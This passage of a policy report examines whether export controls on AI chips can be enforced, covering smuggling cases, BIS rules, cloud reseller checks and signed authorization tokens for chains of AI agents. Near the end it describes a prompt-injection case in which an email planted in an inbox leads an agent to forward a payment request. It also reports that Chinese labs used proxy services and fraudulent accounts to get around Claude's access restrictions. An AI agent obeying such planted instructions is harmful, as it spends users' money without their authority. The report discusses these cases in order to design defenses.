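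In the December indictment, prosecutors allege that Shao worked with Megaspeed to obtain restricted technology and arrange its shipment to China, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant and denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about servers, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

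Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A careful census could account for each chip that Nvidia's records show Megaspeed received. It would be more convincing if the firm answered to somebody other than Megaspeed and checked the serial numbers stored in the chips, not just those on the boxes.

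### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips". He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

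Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them. This is close to the defence that a knowledge standard allows. His statement could be true even if large numbers of Nvidia's chips reach China, because it covers only what Nvidia believed about its direct customers. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said their users are "not my customers" and called identifying end users "a real problem for the world, for us".

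Nvidia is at a distance from a server maker's customers because it has no contract with them. But it is also one of the few companies in the chain with enough power to demand information, because server makers badly want its chips. It could make supplies conditional on knowing which data centre each server is for, much as a manufacturer can limit its distributors to named end users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned of from recent news reports. Reporters had evidently found out more about the ownership of such a large customer than Nvidia had.

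The company's relationship with Megaspeed was unusually close at the top. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed after Singapore detained her, to ask what was going on. A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

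### How many chips have reached China?

The newest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 4 December 2026). The firm derives this from its own data on the chip industry. An eight-chip server of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 draws roughly ten kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million chips. The number of chips would be smaller if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling or if many of the chips are newer models that use more power.

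Even at $200,000 each, 150,000 servers would be worth $30 billion. American prosecutions cover about $3 billion, counting all $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is roughly right, prosecutors have brought charges over perhaps a tenth of the trade.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI compares Chinese and Malaysian public customs records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of about $3.2 billion.

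This gap is the reverse of the one in Central Asia, where European exports to Kyrgyzstan were missing from Kyrgyz customs records. That makes sense if the goods were smuggled. A company breaking Malaysian or American rules has a reason to hide the shipment as it leaves Malaysia, but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs officers, who don't have to enforce American law.

Part of such a gap can have an innocent explanation, because customs officers often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a server went to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, while China might still record an import from Malaysia. The method also covers only one route and misses anything smuggled past Chinese customs or labelled as something other than a server. The gap is therefore better evidence of a large route through Malaysia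 than of how much reached China overall.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of the AI computing power available to China. This share measures how far export controls have limited China's access to computing, but it isn't a smuggling rate, because much of the remote access was legal.

### The chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

A barred company can also enter the chain before a chip exists. The United States had barred manufacturers from using American technology to make advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor sold by Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List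 in January 2025.

A foundry relies heavily on what its customer tells it. It can see the pattern it is printing, but it doesn't necessarily know how powerful the finished product will be, because AI processors often combine several pieces of silicon with fast memory in one package, and another company may do that work. A designer could truthfully describe a modest-looking piece of silicon when ordering it and not mention the processor it will become part of.

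BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that reverses the burden of proof. It tells foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a relatively advanced process, of the "16/14 nanometer" generation or newer, is a restricted AI chip. The foundry then needs a licence to send it to China and many other places unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer after a review, or the designer has the temporary status of "authorized" designer.
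2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

Approved designers are on a public list, so a foundry no longer has to decide for itself whether to believe them. The authorized category is for companies that BIS has not yet reviewed. At first it covered designers based in Taiwan and many countries friendly to the United States, as long as they had no parent in China. Designers then had to apply for approval to keep this status. Foundries must also collect information about these designers and report their orders to BIS.

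Counting transistors is much better than asking a customer what a chip is for. A packaging company can estimate the number from the chip itself, and it normally has no reason to help a designer it has just met. The limit is crude, because a designer can stay below it and link many small chips together, though the result will usually be less efficient. The rule also doesn't cover what happens to chips after packaging. It wouldn't have prevented the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case, because Nvidia's designs are legitimate and the diversion began after the chips were already in servers.

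### Checking where a chip is

Members of Congress want AI chips to provide evidence of their location. The most demanding method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

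Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and a server there gets a valid reply from it after ten milliseconds. An evader can add delay but can't remove it, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That means it isn't in southern China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

A slow reply is much less informative. After 40 milliseconds the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, which includes most of China, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. A missing reply is ambiguous too, because the chip may be switched off, broken or in a military laboratory with no internet connection. But if several thousand servers stop replying in the same fortnight, an investigator should visit the buyer. In the Super Micro case, that visit could have happened in May 2025, three months before the August audit. Replicas with borrowed stickers could not have replied, because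 they would have had no key.

A location check depends on how well the designer protects the chip's secret key, because evaders might copy the key and use it on a cheap device in Singapore. The check also can't identify the chip's user. A chip in Malaysia passes whether its owner rents it to a local hospital or to a Chinese company that US rules bar from buying it.

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law in early December. The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company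 attestations or signals from the chip could each satisfy this requirement.

The choice among these verification methods would matter more than whether the bill passes. An attestation would add another signature to a chain that already has many, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for the kind of audit the bill would allow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

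The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. But Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps verify chips' identity and location beyond its immediate customers, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The company will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

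Companies have a better objection, which is that customers may distrust the technology. Huang warned that not every customer or country would accept it. A foreign government may suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company could also report other things, or that Washington could have it switched off. Nvidia argued in 2025 that "kill switches" in chips would help hackers. A timed reply doesn't need a kill switch or access to the customer's data, but a buyer would have to trust the designer about that or have an independent expert examine the chip's software. If buyers chose Chinese chips instead, American officials would lose sight of those data centres altogether.

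## Can cloud providers verify who uses computing power sold through resellers?

A company can use advanced chips without owning any by renting them by the hour in a data centre abroad, sending its data over the internet and downloading the results. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could ship to China without a licence. American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

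### From the chip's owner to the tenant

Suppose the weather institute rents computing power instead of buying servers. A leasing company owns 2,000 chips and leases them to an operator, which runs a data centre in Malaysia. The operator sells its capacity to a cloud firm, which supplies the software that lets customers log in. The cloud firm sells through resellers, who know the local language and offer credit. One reseller rents 800 chips to the institute, the tenant.

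| Party | What it can see of identity | What it can see of the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The operator that pays the lease | Little, unless the lease allows inspections |
| Operator | The cloud firm | Electricity use and the volume of network traffic |
| Cloud firm | The reseller's account, and the internet addresses from which people log in | How many chips are running, for how long, and how much data they exchange |
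| Reseller | The tenant's name, payment details and whatever documents it requests | The chips and hours on the bill |
| Tenant | Its own staff, and anyone else it lets log in | Everything |

A manufacturer can't monitor a server after shipping it, but a cloud firm can monitor rented chips for as long as the rental lasts. However, the reseller has most of the information about who the customer is. If an AI laboratory in Shenzhen rents the 800 chips in the weather institute's name, the reseller sees the institute's documents and the cloud firm sees 800 busy chips. Neither looks odd alone, because forecasters use a lot of computing power. Someone who compared the two might notice that the chips had run without a break for six weeks, whereas forecasts usually run on a daily schedule.

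Internet addresses are of limited help in identifying the user, because the laboratory can route its connection through a computer in Jakarta. The tenant can also sublet the chips, which adds another party that the cloud firm cannot see.

### Early plans to identify cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud firms to identify their largest customers, as banks do. Most customers would fall below the threshold for these checks. Firms would keep records on those above it and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would allow finer control than a ban on selling chips, because officials could limit a customer's computing power or suspend it at any time.

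In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer identification programmes. The proposal was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers to attack American targets. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so a subpoena to the American provider produced no useful name. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer, including a reseller's customer, who used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

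The Commerce Department had published an outline of the plan in September 2021, and twenty-one parties commented on it. They reported that providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Some predicted that the rule would fail because experienced hackers know how to get past identity checks.

The proposal also had a large gap because it covered only American providers and the firms reselling their services. A Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers would not have had to identify its customers.

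No final rule seems to have followed. The duties concerning resellers and AI training were based on an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order on identifying direct customers.

### Chips for Chinese companies, at home and abroad

BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore use rented computing power freely as long as they didn't receive controlled software or technology.

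The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first departed from this in January 2026, in a rule that otherwise relaxed controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply, case by case, to sell China some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the best. The exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users based in, or with parent companies in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran.

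The same rule requires an American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test the chips before they leave. BIS demanded an independent check of how fast the chips are but accepted a secondhand check of who will use them. The secondhand check matters because many chips are involved. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, puts the number of Nvidia and AMD chips that the United States approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 at nearly 900,000. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns exporters in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that a buyer's certificate will not outweigh other signs that it is false.

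A second dispute concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a licence to sell them advanced chips since November 2023. In January 2025 it moved that requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, says it did. A seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia even if Malaysian-owned buyers need none. Genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

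The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, considers this an admission that BIS had let the requirement lapse for a year. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) objects that the guidance gave chip producers no new duties to investigate their buyers. Estimates of how many chips were acquired are rough. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China acquired hundreds of thousands.

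The guidance applied only to buyers, so a Chinese company whose Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy chips could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese firms' rental of chips became a political problem in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Enforcement staff at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

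The interim rule followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

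| Transaction | When it needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere | The supplier knows the centre will give companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media |
| Taking on such customers later | The data centre starts serving them above the threshold | The same |
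| Continuing to serve such customers from before the rule | Within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027 | The same, though lawyers find the wording unclear |
| Supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Always | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, and the supplier reports the sale |

A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Companies that ignore the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of chips. BIS included the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. It also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

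The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted AI processor. The remaining options depend on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

#### How much is "significant"?

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. BIS calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. At $300,000 each, those servers would cost about $28 million, less than 1% of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia servers.

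760 H200s are few compared with what the largest AI models need. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform that many. A single data centre that rents a Chinese company enough chips for a run of that size would therefore need a licence.

Several sites count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains to mean networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 700 chips in each of two buildings and running them together.

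#### What a provider must know

Data centres, chip exporters and foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a chip supplier needs a licence under the new end-use control only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS defines "knowledge" broadly enough to cover a supplier that ignores a high probability of that use, though not one that made a reasonable inquiry and was convincingly deceived.

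The rule also applies to chips rather than rentals. BIS's powers are built around physical goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts. The House had passed a bill to give it that power. That question does not arise under the November rule when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre, because that is an ordinary export. BIS has a weaker legal case for regulating an operator that bought its chips lawfully and takes on a Chinese tenant two years later, because no chip moves and the operator sells only computing time. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

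### How this compares with banking

The word "indirect" extends the rule to customers of a provider's customers. In banking, FATF said in 2016 that a correspondent bank need not carry out due diligence on a respondent's individual customers, so on paper a cloud firm's duty is more demanding than a New York bank's.

But FATF made an exception for payable-through accounts, requiring the correspondent to be able to identify the customers who use them directly. A reseller's tenant is in much the same position, since it directly logs in to the cloud firm's machines and gives them instructions. The November rule looks less extreme compared with that exception than with the ordinary rule for correspondents.

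FATF's practical objection is also weaker here. A correspondent bank's respondents might have a billion customers between them, whereas few tenants can afford to rent 760 advanced chips at once. At an illustrative $3 an hour for each chip, 760 chips bring in about $1.6 million a month, so a cost of $20,000 to check each tenant would be small by comparison.

This advantage shrinks if BIS adds together all the Chinese customers at a data centre. Morrison Foerster's advice to consider keeping those customers' computing separate suggests that it may. A cloud firm with 1,000 tenants renting ten chips each would cross the threshold if 77 of the tenants had Chinese parent companies. To know whether it had crossed the threshold, the firm would need to find out who owns every tenant, including small ones whose accounts earn less than a proper check costs.

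### What the earlier evidence predicts

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but the record of banks, exporters and oil insurers supports some tentative predictions.

#### Attestations

Cloud firms will probably have each reseller sign a statement that it has no Chinese tenants, and many will check nothing further. Under a knowledge standard, the statement gives a cloud firm most of the protection it needs as long as no evidence contradicts it, much as attestations protected insurers under the oil price cap. Resellers with the most to gain from signing will make most of the false statements.

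Nvidia's experience suggests that asking for more documents will help only a little. According to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), Chinese firms used companies abroad to meet Nvidia's conditions for large buyers. These buyers had to provide at least three years of company records and proof that most of their managers and owners were not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed, for instance, already had a corporate history because it grew out of the foreign arm of a Chinese games company.

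The exception for American companies could be exploited in the same way. Kenyon cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sold advanced chips to firms that were American on paper but under Chinese control. Such a buyer might pass as exempt in Malaysia unless someone traced its owners.

The exception for recommender systems depends on the workload rather than the owner, so it is even harder to verify from paperwork. A social media company can use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. If the prediction is right, Chinese tenants will describe a growing share of their rented computing as recommendation, and few providers will check.

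#### Split accounts

Danske Bank's Estonian branch advised customers to split their business among several companies when an American bank asked questions. Cloud customers can split their business more easily, because opening a cloud account takes less effort than opening a bank account. A laboratory that wants 1,600 chips could rent 80 from each of 20 resellers. Each reseller would see a small customer, even though the total is twice the 800-chip threshold.

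If a customer splits a job among 20 resellers that all buy from one cloud firm, that firm has a fair chance of noticing, because the 20 accounts would exchange large amounts of data with one another. Splitting the job among unrelated cloud firms should be much harder to detect, because no single firm would see all of it.

Technology limits the splitting of work across data centres more than the law does. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 29,000 H200s running at 40% of peak speed. To stay under the threshold at every site, it would have to use 39 data centres, and the connections between them would be far slower than those inside one building. Splitting should therefore be most common for work that divides easily, such as running a finished model for many users or producing training data. Some splitting may be lawful if each data centre stays below the threshold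 and the sites don't count as linked.

#### Refusing whole regions

Banks that found it too expensive to tell honest respondent banks from dishonest ones closed accounts across whole countries. Cloud firms and chip suppliers will probably respond similarly by turning away small resellers in the five listed countries and any tenant with a Chinese shareholder. Deutsche Bank kept its riskiest Estonian client for years because the client's parent company was valuable. Likewise, a cloud firm will probably apply for a licence to keep a Chinese tenant worth $50 million a year, but close the account of a university in Jakarta that it can't easily classify.

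Researchers could test this by comparing prices and refusals in the five countries with those in similar countries nearby. They should also track where refused customers went, because a refused reseller can buy from another reseller. Similarly, banks that lost their correspondents sometimes reached New York through a neighbouring bank, which put them one step further from scrutiny.

### Resold access to AI models

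AI companies also sell access to finished models over the internet, charging by the amount of text processed. Customers resell this access too, and there is already some evidence about this kind of resale.

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in order to train their own models on its answers. The laboratories gained access through commercial proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access to customers whom the AI company would refuse. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

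OpenAI gave a congressional committee a similar account that month. It said that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls, so they have reason to emphasize the problem. They also have the best evidence, because they received the requests on their own systems. If Anthropic's account is accurate, splitting accounts and hiding behind a reseller are already routine at a scale few banks have reported.

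Anthropic says it linked the accounts to particular laboratories by comparing internet addresses and patterns in the requests, without needing the proxy services to name their customers. This monitoring provided a check that did not rely on evidence from the reseller. However, it identified the laboratories after the 16 million exchanges had taken place, and they kept the answers they had received.

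### Can a provider just watch and switch off?

Supporters of cloud controls answer most of these worries by pointing out that a provider can stop service at any moment, while nobody can recall a smuggled chip. They are right about the chips. If a cloud firm discovers that a customer posing as a weather institute is a front company, it still has the machines and can rent them to someone else the same day. An export control officer who discovers that a shipment went to a front company may never find the servers.

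Cutting off a tenant's access prevents further use but does not recover what the tenant has already computed. A trained model is a file, and a tenant that saves its progress every few hours can download the latest version and continue training elsewhere.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how quickly the tenant can replace the lost computing power. BIS warned in 2024 that hackers who had finished with one set of American servers could quickly move to another. Suppose a provider takes 30 days on average to detect a barred tenant. If the tenant needs two days to open new accounts, it has access 94% of the time. If it needs 60 days to find another thousand chips in one place, it has access 33% of the time. Cut-offs should therefore work much better against large training runs, which need scarce capacity, than against proxy services that can open accounts by the thousand. They would work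 even better if providers told one another whom they had cut off.

The provider must also detect the tenant. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that cloud firms already hold enough non-confidential data to estimate how much computing power a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one. These estimates would expose a supposed weather institute whose workload was implausible for weather research, and would make the recommender exception easier to police. They would not reveal the tenant's nationality, because a Chinese laboratory and an Indonesian one training similar models would produce similar readings. The cloud firm would still need the reseller's information or other evidence of who was logging in.

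Monitoring gives the provider a reason to investigate, but the provider may choose not to. A provider that earns $1.6 million a month from a suspicious tenant will be tempted to keep it as a customer, as Deutsche Bank kept Danske's Estonian branch. Its decision probably depends more on whether it expects BIS to ask for its records than on its software.

### Privacy and competition

Tenants have good reasons not to want a cloud firm to look closely at their work. A drug company's computations may reveal which molecules it is testing, and some cloud firms develop AI models that compete with their tenants'. Counting the chips and hours a tenant uses reveals little of this, but checking its claim that it is forecasting the weather, for example, could mean asking for its code.

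Collecting identity records also raises concerns about privacy and commercial confidentiality. Some commenters on the Commerce Department's 2021 outline of its plan wanted any collection of customer data to comply with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied in its 2024 proposal that the information was either not protected or covered by exemptions. Resellers, like distributors, may also want to keep their customers' names from their suppliers. An independent verifier that confirmed a tenant's identity without passing on its name would address much of this. Someone would have to supervise the verifier, though, to avoid repeating the problems at FBME, whose outside agents nobody inspected.

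Other commenters on the 2021 outline warned that restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. The November rule reduces that risk because it applies to American chips wherever they are, including those inside servers made abroad. A customer therefore gains little by moving from an American cloud firm to a Malaysian one that uses Nvidia hardware, but could still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told China Money Network that Nvidia's chips make advanced AI work faster and easier, but that "they are no longer the only path".

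Among providers that keep using American chips, the rule favours large American ones. In the five listed countries, an American company can receive chips without the new licence if the supplier reports the sale, while a local competitor has to wait for BIS to grant one. Smaller firms also have fewer customers across whom to spread the cost of checks. If they leave the market, reseller chains may become shorter and easier to verify, but customers in those countries would have fewer providers to rent from. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

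## Can permission and identity be checked when AI agents delegate to other agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by operating other software, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment. Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, forming a delegation chain from the person who gave the instruction to the agent that finally acts. A cloud reseller at least has staff who know whom they sold to, whereas some agents exist for only a few minutes. Whoever receives the last request has to judge from the request itself whether anybody authorised it.

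### One booking, three hand-offs

Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI assistant to ship two pallets of chairs from Hamburg to a trade fair in Madrid for no more than €1,200. The assistant hires a freight broker's agent, which hires a carrier's agent, which books the truck.

| Hand-off | What the receiving agent should get | What it may get instead |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker to assistant | The cargo, the route, the €1,200 limit and the reason for the trip | All of this, plus standing access to the company's email and bank account |
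| Assistant to broker's agent | The cargo, the route, a limit, the reason, and proof that the furniture maker wants the booking | "Two pallets, Hamburg to Madrid", sent under the assistant's own login |
| Broker's agent to carrier's agent | The same, with a lower limit that leaves room for the broker's fee | Two addresses and the broker's account number |

By the last hand-off, the user's identity, limit and purpose may all have been lost. The carrier's agent can confirm that a real broker sent the order, but not that the furniture maker exists or what it agreed to pay. It also cannot determine that the chairs will be useless if they arrive after the fair.

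Some of these omissions are deliberate. A broker that sees a limit of €1,200 may well quote €1,200, so the assistant has good reason not to disclose the limit.

An agent can cause harm when it delegates a task without passing on the user's limits. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An attacker has planted a request for payment in one of the emails. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted the invoices read. The payment service receives a valid login, so it makes the payment.

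### What existing access tokens record

An agent usually identifies itself with an access token, data it sends with each request. Under OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password, the user approves the app and an authorization server issues the token. This works well when one user connects one app to one service.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, the service they contact can't identify which one made a request.

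For longer chains, the main existing standard is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which dates from 2020. In the freight example, it could work like this:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server the furniture maker's token, along with its own token to show who is asking.
2. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the furniture maker as the subject and the assistant as the "actor".
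3. The broker's agent later exchanges that token for another one, which names the broker's agent as the current actor and lists the assistant as an earlier one.

The standard calls this delegation. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names the furniture maker but not the assistant. The server's operator decides which kind of token to issue.

A token can list every actor without limiting what they may do. The assistant can ask for a token with fewer permissions than the furniture maker's, and the server can insist on one, but the standard requires neither. The carrier could therefore receive a token that correctly names the furniture maker, the assistant and the broker's agent, and also permits a payment of €50,000. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) likewise argues that authority should narrow at each hand-off, but that no one computes or enforces this reduction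 in the token.

If the furniture maker cancels the assistant's permission, the broker's new token may keep working until it expires, unless the operator has built a way to pass on the cancellation. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to make the list of actors verifiable, describes the names of earlier actors as "informational only".

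### A token that shrinks at each hand-off

Scope attenuation is the rule that each agent may pass on only part of the authority it received, never more. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds this rule into a token for agents, the Agent Identity Protocol. The token is a series of signed blocks, and every agent that delegates adds one. A token of this kind for the freight booking might contain three:

| Signer | Recipient | Permitted actions | Spending ceiling |
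|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | Assistant | Book freight, buy insurance | €1,200 |
| Assistant | Broker's agent | Book freight | €1,100 |
| Broker's agent | Carrier's agent | Book freight | €1,000 |

Each signer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to forge it. When the carrier's agent tries to book the truck, the booking system checks every signature, compares each block with the one before it, and checks that the token hasn't expired or been passed on too many times. If the broker's agent writes €5,000 in its own block, the comparison fails. If it changes the furniture maker's block, the signature no longer matches.

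The booking system therefore reads the limit the furniture maker signed instead of relying on three parties to repeat it. A pharmacy does much the same when it checks a serial number with the manufacturer instead of relying on its wholesalers.

Each token limits the amount that can be spent under it but doesn't track the total across tokens. The furniture maker allowed €1,200 in all, but the broker's agent could hire two carriers at €1,000 each and both tokens would pass. Prakash leaves the software that runs the agents to add up the spending, but in this chain that software belongs to several companies. The token also shows the carrier the furniture maker's full limit and the broker's margin, which the furniture maker and the broker would rather hide.

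Comparing permissions is harder than comparing prices. A computer can easily tell that €1,100 is less than €1,200, but not whether "arrange transport" is narrower than "book freight". Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for describing permissions, so a check meant to reject wider permissions can't run automatically.

Prakash assumes that whoever performs the checks is honest. But a carrier earns money only if the booking goes through, so it has a reason to skip them, just as a reseller profits from not asking about its customer. The furniture maker's bank would be a better verifier because it has less to gain from ignoring the limit.

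### Tests of signed chains

Several researchers built and tested such designs in 2026 and found that the checks take very little time. Prakash had one agent delegate a task to another, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of about 2,750, or 0.086%. Each hand-off adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

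Prakash also made 600 attempts to cheat, 100 each of six kinds, including widened permissions, expired tokens and forged signatures. The protocol rejected all 600, while an ordinary signed token stopped 400. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because repeating the same attack 100 times against a fixed rule mostly shows that the rule works as written. The ordinary token missed two kinds of attack, delegating too many times and leaving the reason for a delegation blank, and only Prakash's protocol has rules about those. An agent can satisfy the rule about reasons by entering any text.

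*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a different design for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. In the test, a client's request for reimbursement of a medical bill passed from a patient's agent to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's. Each agent signed its own request and forwarded a protected record of what the patient's agent had authorised.

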